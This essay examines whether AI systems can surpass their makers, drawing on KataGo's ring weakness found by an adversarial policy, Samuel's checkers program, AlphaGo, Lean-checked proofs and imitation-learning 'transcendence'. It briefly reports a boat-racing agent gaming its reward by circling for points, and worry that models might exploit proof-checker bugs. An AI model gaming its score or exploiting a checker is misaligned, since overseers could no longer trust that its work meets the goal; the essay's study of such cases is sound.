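# Whether AI systems can exceed the competence of their developers, and how developers' shared blind spots become model errors

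## Developers, training and kinds of error

A computer program that learns from data or practice can become better at a task than the people who built it and still share their mistakes. Builders seldom catch these mistakes because they test the program using the same assumptions they built it with. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, is a well-documented example of such a program.

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than its creator, David Wu. Wu published it in 2019, having first trained a neural network only in about 2017. He is a decent club player, around amateur 3 dan, according to *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身*, a 2020 interview on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines about 4,000 positions before each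 move.

They then trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the trick from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than nine in ten games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Professionals and enthusiasts had been practising with KataGo for about three years by then, and as far as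 Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw.

Nobody fully understands why the network gets rings wrong. Wu offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes, but some eyes are false and give no protection. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself. Loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets the answer wrong. Wu says people also misjudge the shape at first, but usually learn quickly once someone explains it.

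### What a team chooses and what training adds

A neural network like KataGo's is a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values, so nobody programmed KataGo's mistake about rings directly. The developers choose the network's shape, the data it learns from, the labels that count as right answers, the objective (the score that training is meant to improve) and the tests.

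Some of Wu's choices came from knowing Go. A fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite corner, so Wu gave the network a way to combine information from the whole board in a single step. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that KataGo builds on, had no such mechanism. Wu also made changes that had little to do with Go, such as shifting the balance of the training data to compensate for the fact that each game provides many examples of good and bad moves but only one final result.

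The program learned to play well through a loop that needs no human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search plays those moves forward to find better ones than the network would have picked alone. The program plays many games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the player who won, and the loop starts again.

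Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually trained in several stages. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the first, pretraining, as learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of web pages, books and articles. This produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to continue, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a question, it may add more questions instead of answering.

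Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of thousands to millions of labelled examples, each pairing a request with the kind of reply the team wants. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of an example reply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several of the model's outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Most of the scores are therefore predictions of what the raters would have preferred, on outputs they never saw. Scores can also come from a source other than people, such as the result of the game in KataGo's case.

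Developers use evaluation to decide which version of a model to release and which faults to fix, though evaluation doesn't directly change the model's parameters. They often use a held-out test, a set of cases kept out of training, to estimate how well the model will perform. These cases usually come from the same collection as the training data, so any kind of case that nobody collected is missing from both.

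### Who the developers are

The development team is everyone whose choices shape a model before release: engineers, data collectors, labellers, evaluators and, increasingly, the AI models that help them. This team can be large and scattered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which describes how the company built and tested the models, has sections on training data and crowd workers. Anthropic says the data includes public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-produced) data. KataGo is also no longer one person's work. Volunteers lend their computers for its training, and in April 2026 the project began using a strong new network that outside contributors had trained.

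The claim that a model has surpassed "its developers" is ambiguous. The speaker could mean the engineers, the people whose text or games the model imitates, or its supervisors, meaning the people or models whose labels, ratings or demonstrations train it. The speaker could also mean the whole field, in which case the standard is the best that anyone in the discipline can do.

Whether an AI system exceeds its developers' competence depends on what it is compared with. A hypothetical chatbot that answers tax questions may know far more tax law than the engineers who built it and give better answers than most of the forum posts it learned from. It may still do no better than the accountants who rated its replies, and worse than a specialist in the one treaty a user asks about. A journalist could fairly report either that the chatbot beats its developers or that it does not.

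Outdoing the engineers is the least surprising of these achievements, since they may have no special skill at the task. Wu's amateur rank did not limit KataGo. Outdoing the whole field is a much stronger claim, but evidence from Go supports it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human players then improved by breaking away from traditional strategies in response to AlphaGo's unconventional ones. They could hardly have learned so much from the program if someone in the field had already known it.

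### What "more competent" means

Competence is competence at some task, over some range of cases. Write $s(f,x)$ for the score that a player or model $f$ gets on case $x$, and $D$ for the distribution of cases, that is, how often each kind turns up. Then the competence of $f$ on $D$ is its expected score:

$$C_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,s(f,x)\,]$$

A change in $D$ can reverse a verdict even if the model doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program wins 99% of ordinary games and 3% of games in which a ring appears. If rings appear in one game in ten thousand, the program wins 98.99% of games overall, and ordinary tests would not detect the difference from 99%. But against an opponent who can create a ring in every game, it wins only 3%. This is roughly how KataGo can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a trick that an amateur could counter.

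Whether an AI system outperforms people also depends on the conditions of play. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, won a best-of-three match against KataGo, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called it an encouraging sign of human capabilities. But Shin had a two-stone head start in each game because, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points and reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The match is good evidence about play under these conditions, but it doesn't change the ranking on even terms.

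Careful researchers state such conditions when they call a program superhuman. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) does so for Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro won 97 of 100 completed games against people with online ratings from 1450 to 2006. The researchers concluded only that it was better than players of that level. They called it superhuman only after a 20-game match against the top human player, at the same fast time limit.

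A system $f$ can outperform a human $h$ on average without doing at least as well in every case, which requires $s(f,x) \ge s(h,x)$ for every $x$. Strong programs can fall well short of perfect play even in small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested a standard AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, a game simple enough that an exact solver can determine who should win from any position. The program played against itself, and the researchers selected 814 positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move. That player went on to win from 117 of them, about 14%, because the opponent (the same program) failed to take advantage.

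A model can outperform every member of a group but still do worse than their combined judgment. Suppose three doctors each read 80 of 100 scans correctly and a model reads 88 correctly. If the doctors make their errors independently, a majority vote among them gets about 90 right, which is better than the model. But if all three misread the same 20 scans, the vote still gets only 80 right, and the model does better. So whether a model outperforms its developers as a group depends on how their mistakes overlap, as well as on how many they make.

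### Independent errors, shared errors and blind spots

Errors are independent when a mistake by one person or model doesn't change the chance that another makes the same mistake. Two clerks who copy phone numbers from the same list will each mistype some digits, usually in different places. If each gets one number in ten wrong, both will be wrong on the same number about once in a hundred.

A shared error, also called a correlated error, is one that several people or models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Pupils who all give the wrong date for a battle because their textbook misprints it have made a shared error. Difficulty can also cause shared errors, since many people who have never met get the same hard questions wrong. The distinction between shared and independent errors matters for a model that learns from many people, because averaging their answers tends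 to cancel independent errors and keep shared ones.

A blind spot is a class of cases that a team gets wrong or leaves out, and that its own checks cannot reveal because they rest on the same assumption as the work. For example, villagers might write directions telling visitors to "turn left at the old bakery" and test them on their neighbours, who all arrive. The bakery closed ten years ago and has no sign, so the first real visitor gets lost. Testing the directions on more neighbours would not have revealed the problem, because they also know where the bakery was. A shared error is not always a blind spot. If pupils all learn a wrong date from their textbook, a teacher with a better book will catch it, but a teacher who marks from the same textbook will not.

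KataGo's trouble with rings fits this definition well. It trained by playing against itself. Its early successes included match wins over two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, but people have since used the ring trick against both. None of these opponents was likely to build a ring on purpose and punish the mistake.

Some of a team's gaps are not blind spots, because the team knows about them and can study them, warn people about them or patch them. Wu spent months on a guide to openings for the small 9×9 board and says that many of its side variations have doubtful evaluations, such as a 70% chance of winning where perfect knowledge would give a definite result, so users can see which evaluations are uncertain. *Adversarial policies in Go* mentions that KataGo trained on hand-built positions to repair a known weakness of Go programs in the flying dagger, a complicated corner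 opening.

A team may also know of a risk and accept some of it, as happened with the rings. Since December 2022 KataGo has started a small share of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The share is small so that the program keeps its strength in normal games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained their own version, which played 18% of its games against a ring-building opponent. They say they were more willing than KataGo's developer to sacrifice ordinary strength. A newly trained attacker still beat their version in 81% of games at a setting of 512 positions per move. Wu now says that KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved.

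Wu's trade-off is a decision with a downside that people can estimate and dispute, and someone running a safety-critical system would probably choose differently. Nobody working on KataGo could have made that decision before Wang and colleagues published their attack, because none of them knew that the rings were a problem.

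## The argument that a machine cannot surpass its makers

KataGo beats Wu easily, though an old argument implies that it should not be able to. The argument runs like this:

1. A program does only what its makers order it to do.
2. Its makers can order only what they know how to do.
3. So a program cannot do more than its makers can.

The argument is flawed because the word "order" is ambiguous. It can mean specifying every step, as a recipe for soup does, or requesting a result, as a diner does when ordering soup and leaving the steps to the cook.

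If an order has to spell out every step, then even KataGo does only what Wu ordered, because the computer carries out arithmetic that his code specifies. But a person can know every step and still be unable to carry them all out. Someone who does one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to do a billion, and a Go network can need that many to assess a single position. Besides, the steps Wu wrote down were those of a training procedure, and he did not know which parameter values it would produce or what good play by his program would look like.

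If an order can simply name a result, people can order things they don't know how to do, as diners who can't cook order meals. This point would be only about wording if the computer had no way to acquire the skill its makers lack. Cooks have their own training, but for most of the argument's history, computers had nothing comparable.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In one of the long notes she added, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. It "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform", she wrote, but it has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". That was a fair comment on a machine that would read its instructions from punched cards and could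 not revise them. The general argument that a machine cannot surpass its makers requires a stronger claim than hers, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform, and this must hold for every program anyone could write.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. To the claim that a machine can never take people by surprise, he first replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated carelessly. This is the weaker part of his reply, since a broken calculator is surprising too. His better point was that people expect no surprises because they wrongly assume that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. In Go, for example, the best line of play follows logically from rules that fit on a page, but nobody knows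 the best line just from learning the rules.

Later in the paper, Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, and he remarked that Lovelace's view seems strange when applied to such a machine. He reported teaching one "child-machine" a few things, but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

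### Samuel's checkers program and the exchange with Wiener

By the end of the decade Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program that learned. It played checkers by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached with a weighted sum,

$$V(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x),$$

where each $\phi_i(x)$ measures one feature of the board position $x$, such as control of the centre, and $w_i$ is the weight which that feature gets. Samuel drew up a list of 38 features from what he knew about the game. He did not know the right weights, or even, for some features, whether having more of them was good or bad.

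The program found weights by playing against itself. At each turn it compared the score of the current position with the score it got by looking ahead, then shifted the weights to bring the two closer. If positions with a strong centre repeatedly scored worse a few moves later, the program lowered the weight on the centre. Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, so the scores always reflected something that helps a player win. One copy of the program, Alpha, changed its weights during play, while another, Beta, kept its own. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

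In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who wrote its program. The program was still far weaker than the best players, and in the mid-1960s it lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world championship. But beating Samuel, who made it, is enough to refute the argument, since the program played with weights that he could not have given it.

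Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science* in May 1960. He argued from the example of learning programs that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this made them dangerous as well as effective. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they might do so years or generations after it has acted, which could be too late.

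Samuel answered in the same journal in September, in a piece subtitled *A Refutation*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel had himself published a report that his program beat him, so he could hardly have been denying it. If by "put in" he meant everything that follows from the program and the rules of checkers, he was right, but in that sense the axioms of arithmetic already contain every theorem that anyone will prove from them, and mathematicians still have to find the proofs. If he meant that the programmer already knew whatever came out, he was wrong, because he did not know in advance what weights his program would learn.

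His separate point about aims is much stronger. Samuel chose winning at checkers as the goal, just as Wu chose winning at Go, and neither program could have made losing its goal instead. But choosing a program's goal doesn't limit its skill, just as an employer can set a task for someone far more able.

It also does not answer Wiener, who worried that people might put in a purpose other than the one they really wanted. Samuel's and Wiener's points both fit a case that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players. The aim of scoring points had come from people, as Samuel said it must, but those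 people had wanted the program to win races.

### Why learning from outcomes breaks the argument

Samuel's features carried part of his own knowledge into the program. Later methods need less from their makers. In outline, learning from outcomes is a loop:

1. The model makes an attempt, with some randomness so that repeated attempts differ.
2. A scorer that the makers supply gives the attempt a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
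3. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable.
4. The adjusted model makes new attempts.

To run this loop, the makers must be able to tell a win from a loss. They do not need to know how to win. The mathematics of the adjustment makes the same point. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces the attempt $y$, and let $R(y)$ be the attempt's score. The average score rises fastest if the parameters move in the direction

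$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This formula makes each attempt more probable in proportion to its score. Its right-hand side contains the model's own attempts and their scores, but no expert's answer. Training by imitation instead pulls the model towards examples people supplied, though a model can sometimes outdo those people too.

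Recognising success is often far easier than achieving it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if they could never have solved it. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in a thousand attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Training on the successes makes further successes more common, and a novice could supervise the whole process by checking the answers.

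The loop fails if the model succeeds only once in a trillion attempts, because in practice every score is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. Similarly, a beginner who only plays against a champion loses every game and cannot tell the better losing moves from the worse ones. Self-play avoids this problem in games because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Its wins and losses stay roughly balanced from its first random games onwards, so it can keep learning from the results.

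The second premise holds only in a weaker form. Makers can ask a program only for what they can recognise, or can build something to recognise. This limit matters most where the only available judges are fallible, but it doesn't restrict a program to its makers' own level of skill.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from the results of games it played against itself. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions played on an online server. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the winner's moves. A second network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used both networks. Nobody on the development team played Go nearly as well as Lee Sedol.

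In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move so odd that commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind later found that the network trained on human games put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Imitation alone would almost never have produced it. AlphaGo played the move because its search, using estimates learned from self-play, rated it above the moves that people would have chosen.

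One move in one game is weak evidence, though, and AlphaGo had still learned a good deal from human examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days and 4.9 million of these games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

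In the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network but was worse at Go, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. Because the networks had the same design, the most likely explanation is that learning from human games limited how well the second one played.

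"Without human knowledge" is slightly too strong, because people gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the shape of the network and the search method. They gave it no advice about which moves are good, and it learned this in a different order from people. For example, it mastered ladders, which are chases that can run diagonally across the whole board, surprisingly late in its training, although beginners learn to read them in their first lessons.

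### Proof checkers and tests

The rules of Go determine who has won. Few tasks have such a clear result, but in mathematics a computer can provide one. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a small program, called the kernel, can check that each step follows from the earlier ones. This check requires no insight into the proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted millions of formal problems, and training reinforced the proofs that Lean accepted.

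A checker is also useful after training, because it can reject a model's failures. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. Language models often produce convincing but wrong arguments, but this matters much less if the checker rejects every wrong proof. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

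Programmers use tests in a similar way. They run a model's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests are a weaker check than a proof, because a sorting program that drops duplicate entries can still pass every test on lists without duplicates. But people can use tests or a proof checker without knowing how to produce the work themselves. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind recent mathematical results to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". The forecast may prove too broad, but he is right to draw the boundary at what people can test.

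The proof in Mowshowitz's title is an extreme case of a result that people could check without understanding it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and released it on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge offered no conventional paper and told readers that a written version took up more than 250,000 pages, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

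A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof and described their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one that resembles it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

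In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who works on Lean, explains that its developers had long advised people to run several checkers in the hope that their errors would be independent, so that a bug in one would be absent from the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and a short spate of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any model try this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker, con-leche, that has a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

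People still have to judge whether the theorem is stated correctly. If Mathlib had defined the Riemann hypothesis wrongly, every checker would have accepted a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Getting that definition right is a much smaller task than getting 17 million lines right, and number theorists can read the definition.

### Whom the mathematical results surpass

Mathematical results from the past two years differ considerably in whom they surpass. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models, and its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level questions. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name scored 98% on Tier 4. The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the model also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The mathematicians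 who set the problems knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not take a model beyond what the field can do. But a model that scores this high does surpass any one mathematician's range, because the problems come from many specialities.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, went a little further in 2025. It uses a language model to write programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results after a few months of work. AlphaEvolve therefore surpassed the published record on those 23 problems, but perhaps not what experts could have achieved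 if they had spent the time.

Open problems make a stricter test, because a model that solves one has done something the test's makers could not do when they chose it. Epoch AI has built a benchmark from 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham explains that a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget.

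The clearest case of a model outdoing its whole field comes from theoretical computer science. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula true, where the formula is made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Trying every choice for $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps. Researchers found faster methods over the years, and by August 2026 the record for the general problem was about $1.307^n$ steps, according to an entry in a list of open problems, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 1,000 variables, that is roughly $10^{116}$ steps instead of $10^{301}$, which is still far too many to run, and the number still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the worst cases must always take exponential time. Since about 2001, researchers had assumed it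 when arguing that many other problems are hard.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted it. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows, so the new method is eventually faster than $c^n$ for every fixed $c$ above 1, though not necessarily on formulas of practical size. The method also counts how many choices make the formula true, which is a harder problem. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's web page lists the text as primarily AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". OpenAI reported a similar result from its own model at about the same time.

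Nobody at Anthropic could have specified this algorithm step by step, because nobody knew it. Many specialists had also built on the assumption that no such algorithm exists. A model trained on their papers would have seen that assumption repeatedly, but it found the algorithm anyway. So a model doesn't have to keep every assumption in its training data. It helped that Anthropic had the result formalised in Lean, because a Lean check doesn't depend on whether specialists expected the theorem to be true.

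The Riemann hypothesis is a more important problem, but Claude's work on it is less clear evidence of what a model can do alone. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a member of staff had told Claude to make a serious attempt at it. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, building on decades of work by mathematicians. This fits Samuel's view of aims, since a person chose the question.

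Alpöge played a much larger part in the November proof. By his account, quoted by Mowshowitz, he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions, about the length of a chain of mathematical constructions, was so bold that he expected colleagues to fall out of their chairs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof surpasses everything that mathematicians had managed in 167 years, but a mathematician and a model share the credit for it.

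Such claims depend on an honest account of who contributed what. When OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, mathematicians were already trading rumours about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If a person had supplied the decisive idea, the proof would be just as correct but would be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

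A defender of Samuel could still point out that people supplied the mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That is true, but the same would be true of any proof by a human number theorist, and nobody concludes from this that students cannot surpass the people who wrote their textbooks.

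Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, wonders whether this is mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Go players could study Move 37 and make sense of it fairly soon, but according to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. Wiener warned in 1960 that understanding might lag far behind a machine's work. Checkers certified the proof within a day, so the delay in understanding it does not put the theorem in doubt. But Wiener was thinking of machines that act in the world, where no such certificate is available.

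### What KataGo's weakness does to the word "exceed"

KataGo learned from outcomes much as AlphaGo Zero did. Training on self-play improves a program on the positions that arise when it plays itself, but can leave out others. An earlier possible sign of this problem came in the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee, which Lee won with an unexpected 78th move. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said afterwards that AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but that its estimated chance of winning was still around 70% and did not collapse until move 87.

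The ring attack on KataGo is more serious because it works repeatedly, even against versions trained to resist it. Tseng and colleagues also replaced the usual kind of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A newly trained attacker beat the transformer too, which suggests that the old design was not the cause of the problem.

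This failure does not support the old argument, which predicts that a program will lack the skills its makers lack. Wu and many weaker players can see that a ring is about to die. KataGo's makers had this skill, wanted the program to learn it and supplied examples, but the program still did not learn it reliably. This seems to weaken the premise that a program does only what its makers order.

The attack also means that winning does not put players in a neat order. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Which of the four is best? There is no answer until someone specifies the opponents. Write $W(f,g)$ for the probability that player $f$ beats player $g$ when they take turns to move first. Two natural measures of strength are

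$$A(f)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim P}\,[W(f,g)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(f)=\min_g W(f,g),$$

the average result against some population $P$ of opponents, and the result against whichever opponent is worst for $f$. If $P$ is the world's professionals playing as they normally do, KataGo's average is close to 1. Its worst case is below 3%, which is how often it beat the ring attack when it examined about 4,000 positions per move. A perfect player would score at least a half even in the worst case, so KataGo is a long way from perfect play.

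Professionals' worst case is also close to zero, because their possible opponents include KataGo, so KataGo's defeats don't show that professionals are stronger. But professionals lose to something that plays better Go than they do, while KataGo loses to something that plays worse. People find losing to a weaker player more embarrassing, and it is also more worrying in practice, because nobody would think to look for the danger among weak opponents.

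KataGo plays better than every human in ordinary games of Go, but not in every position or against every opponent. A student who wants advice on an opening can rely on its strength in ordinary games. A company that deploys a learned system where strangers can profit from its mistakes needs one that performs well in nearly every case, because those strangers choose which cases it faces.

Checkers, the game Samuel started with, illustrates the stronger kind of superiority. In 2007, after computations that had begun in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A program that uses their solution cannot lose from the normal starting position, however strange its opponent's plan. Go has far too many positions for anyone to repeat this on a full-sized board.

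## How a model can outdo the people it imitates

A program that learns from outcomes can surpass its developers because its score doesn't depend on their skill. A model that learns only by imitation has no such score. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote, not for writing something better. If weak chess players usually blunder in some position, the model's best prediction is the blunder. So it seems the model can at best match the people it imitates.

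But the model imitates many people at once, and they don't all blunder in the same positions. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is enough for the model to score higher than the best of them, which they call "transcendence."

### Averaging and voting

Suppose there are $k$ experts, which here just means people who supply data, however badly they do the task. Expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, and a randomly chosen expert answers each training question. With unlimited data, a model that learns to predict these answers perfectly ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities:

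$$\bar f(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns on the test questions. A model $\hat f$ achieves transcendence if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that answers in proportion to its probabilities can never do this. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards,

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i),$$

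and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. Asking such a model a question is like asking one of the experts at random. So the pessimistic intuition is correct about plain sampling.

Users can instead use low-temperature sampling, which makes the model give its most probable answer nearly every time. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which behaves the same way when $\tau$ approaches 0.) If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to more than 99%.

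This works much like a vote. Take a question with answers A, B and C, of which B is right. One expert says A 55% of the time and B 45%. Another says C 55% of the time and B 45%. In the average, B has 45%, while A and C have 27.5% each. Plain sampling is right 45% of the time, no better than either expert, but low-temperature sampling is right every time. If each expert had cast one vote for their favourite answer, B would have got none. The model picks B because it pools the experts' second choices as well as their first.

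Zhang and colleagues proved that a model outperforms the best expert it imitates at all sufficiently low sampling temperatures if and only if its most probable answers score higher than that expert does. This can happen even with a single expert, who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread across the possible answers, so the best answer remains the most probable, and at low temperature the model chooses it more often than the expert does.

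Another case involves specialists who are always right on their own topics and guess at random elsewhere. With ten specialists and four possible answers, the right answer gets 32.5% of the probability and each wrong answer gets 22.5%. One specialist who knows the answer is enough to make it the most likely choice, provided that the other nine guess at random.

### Chess players and their blunders

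Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They took about a billion games that people had played on the free server Lichess in 2023 and trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and another on games by players rated up to 1500. The models learned to continue written records of games without being given a board, the rules or anyone's rating.

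The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their ceilings only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed its ceiling at any temperature.

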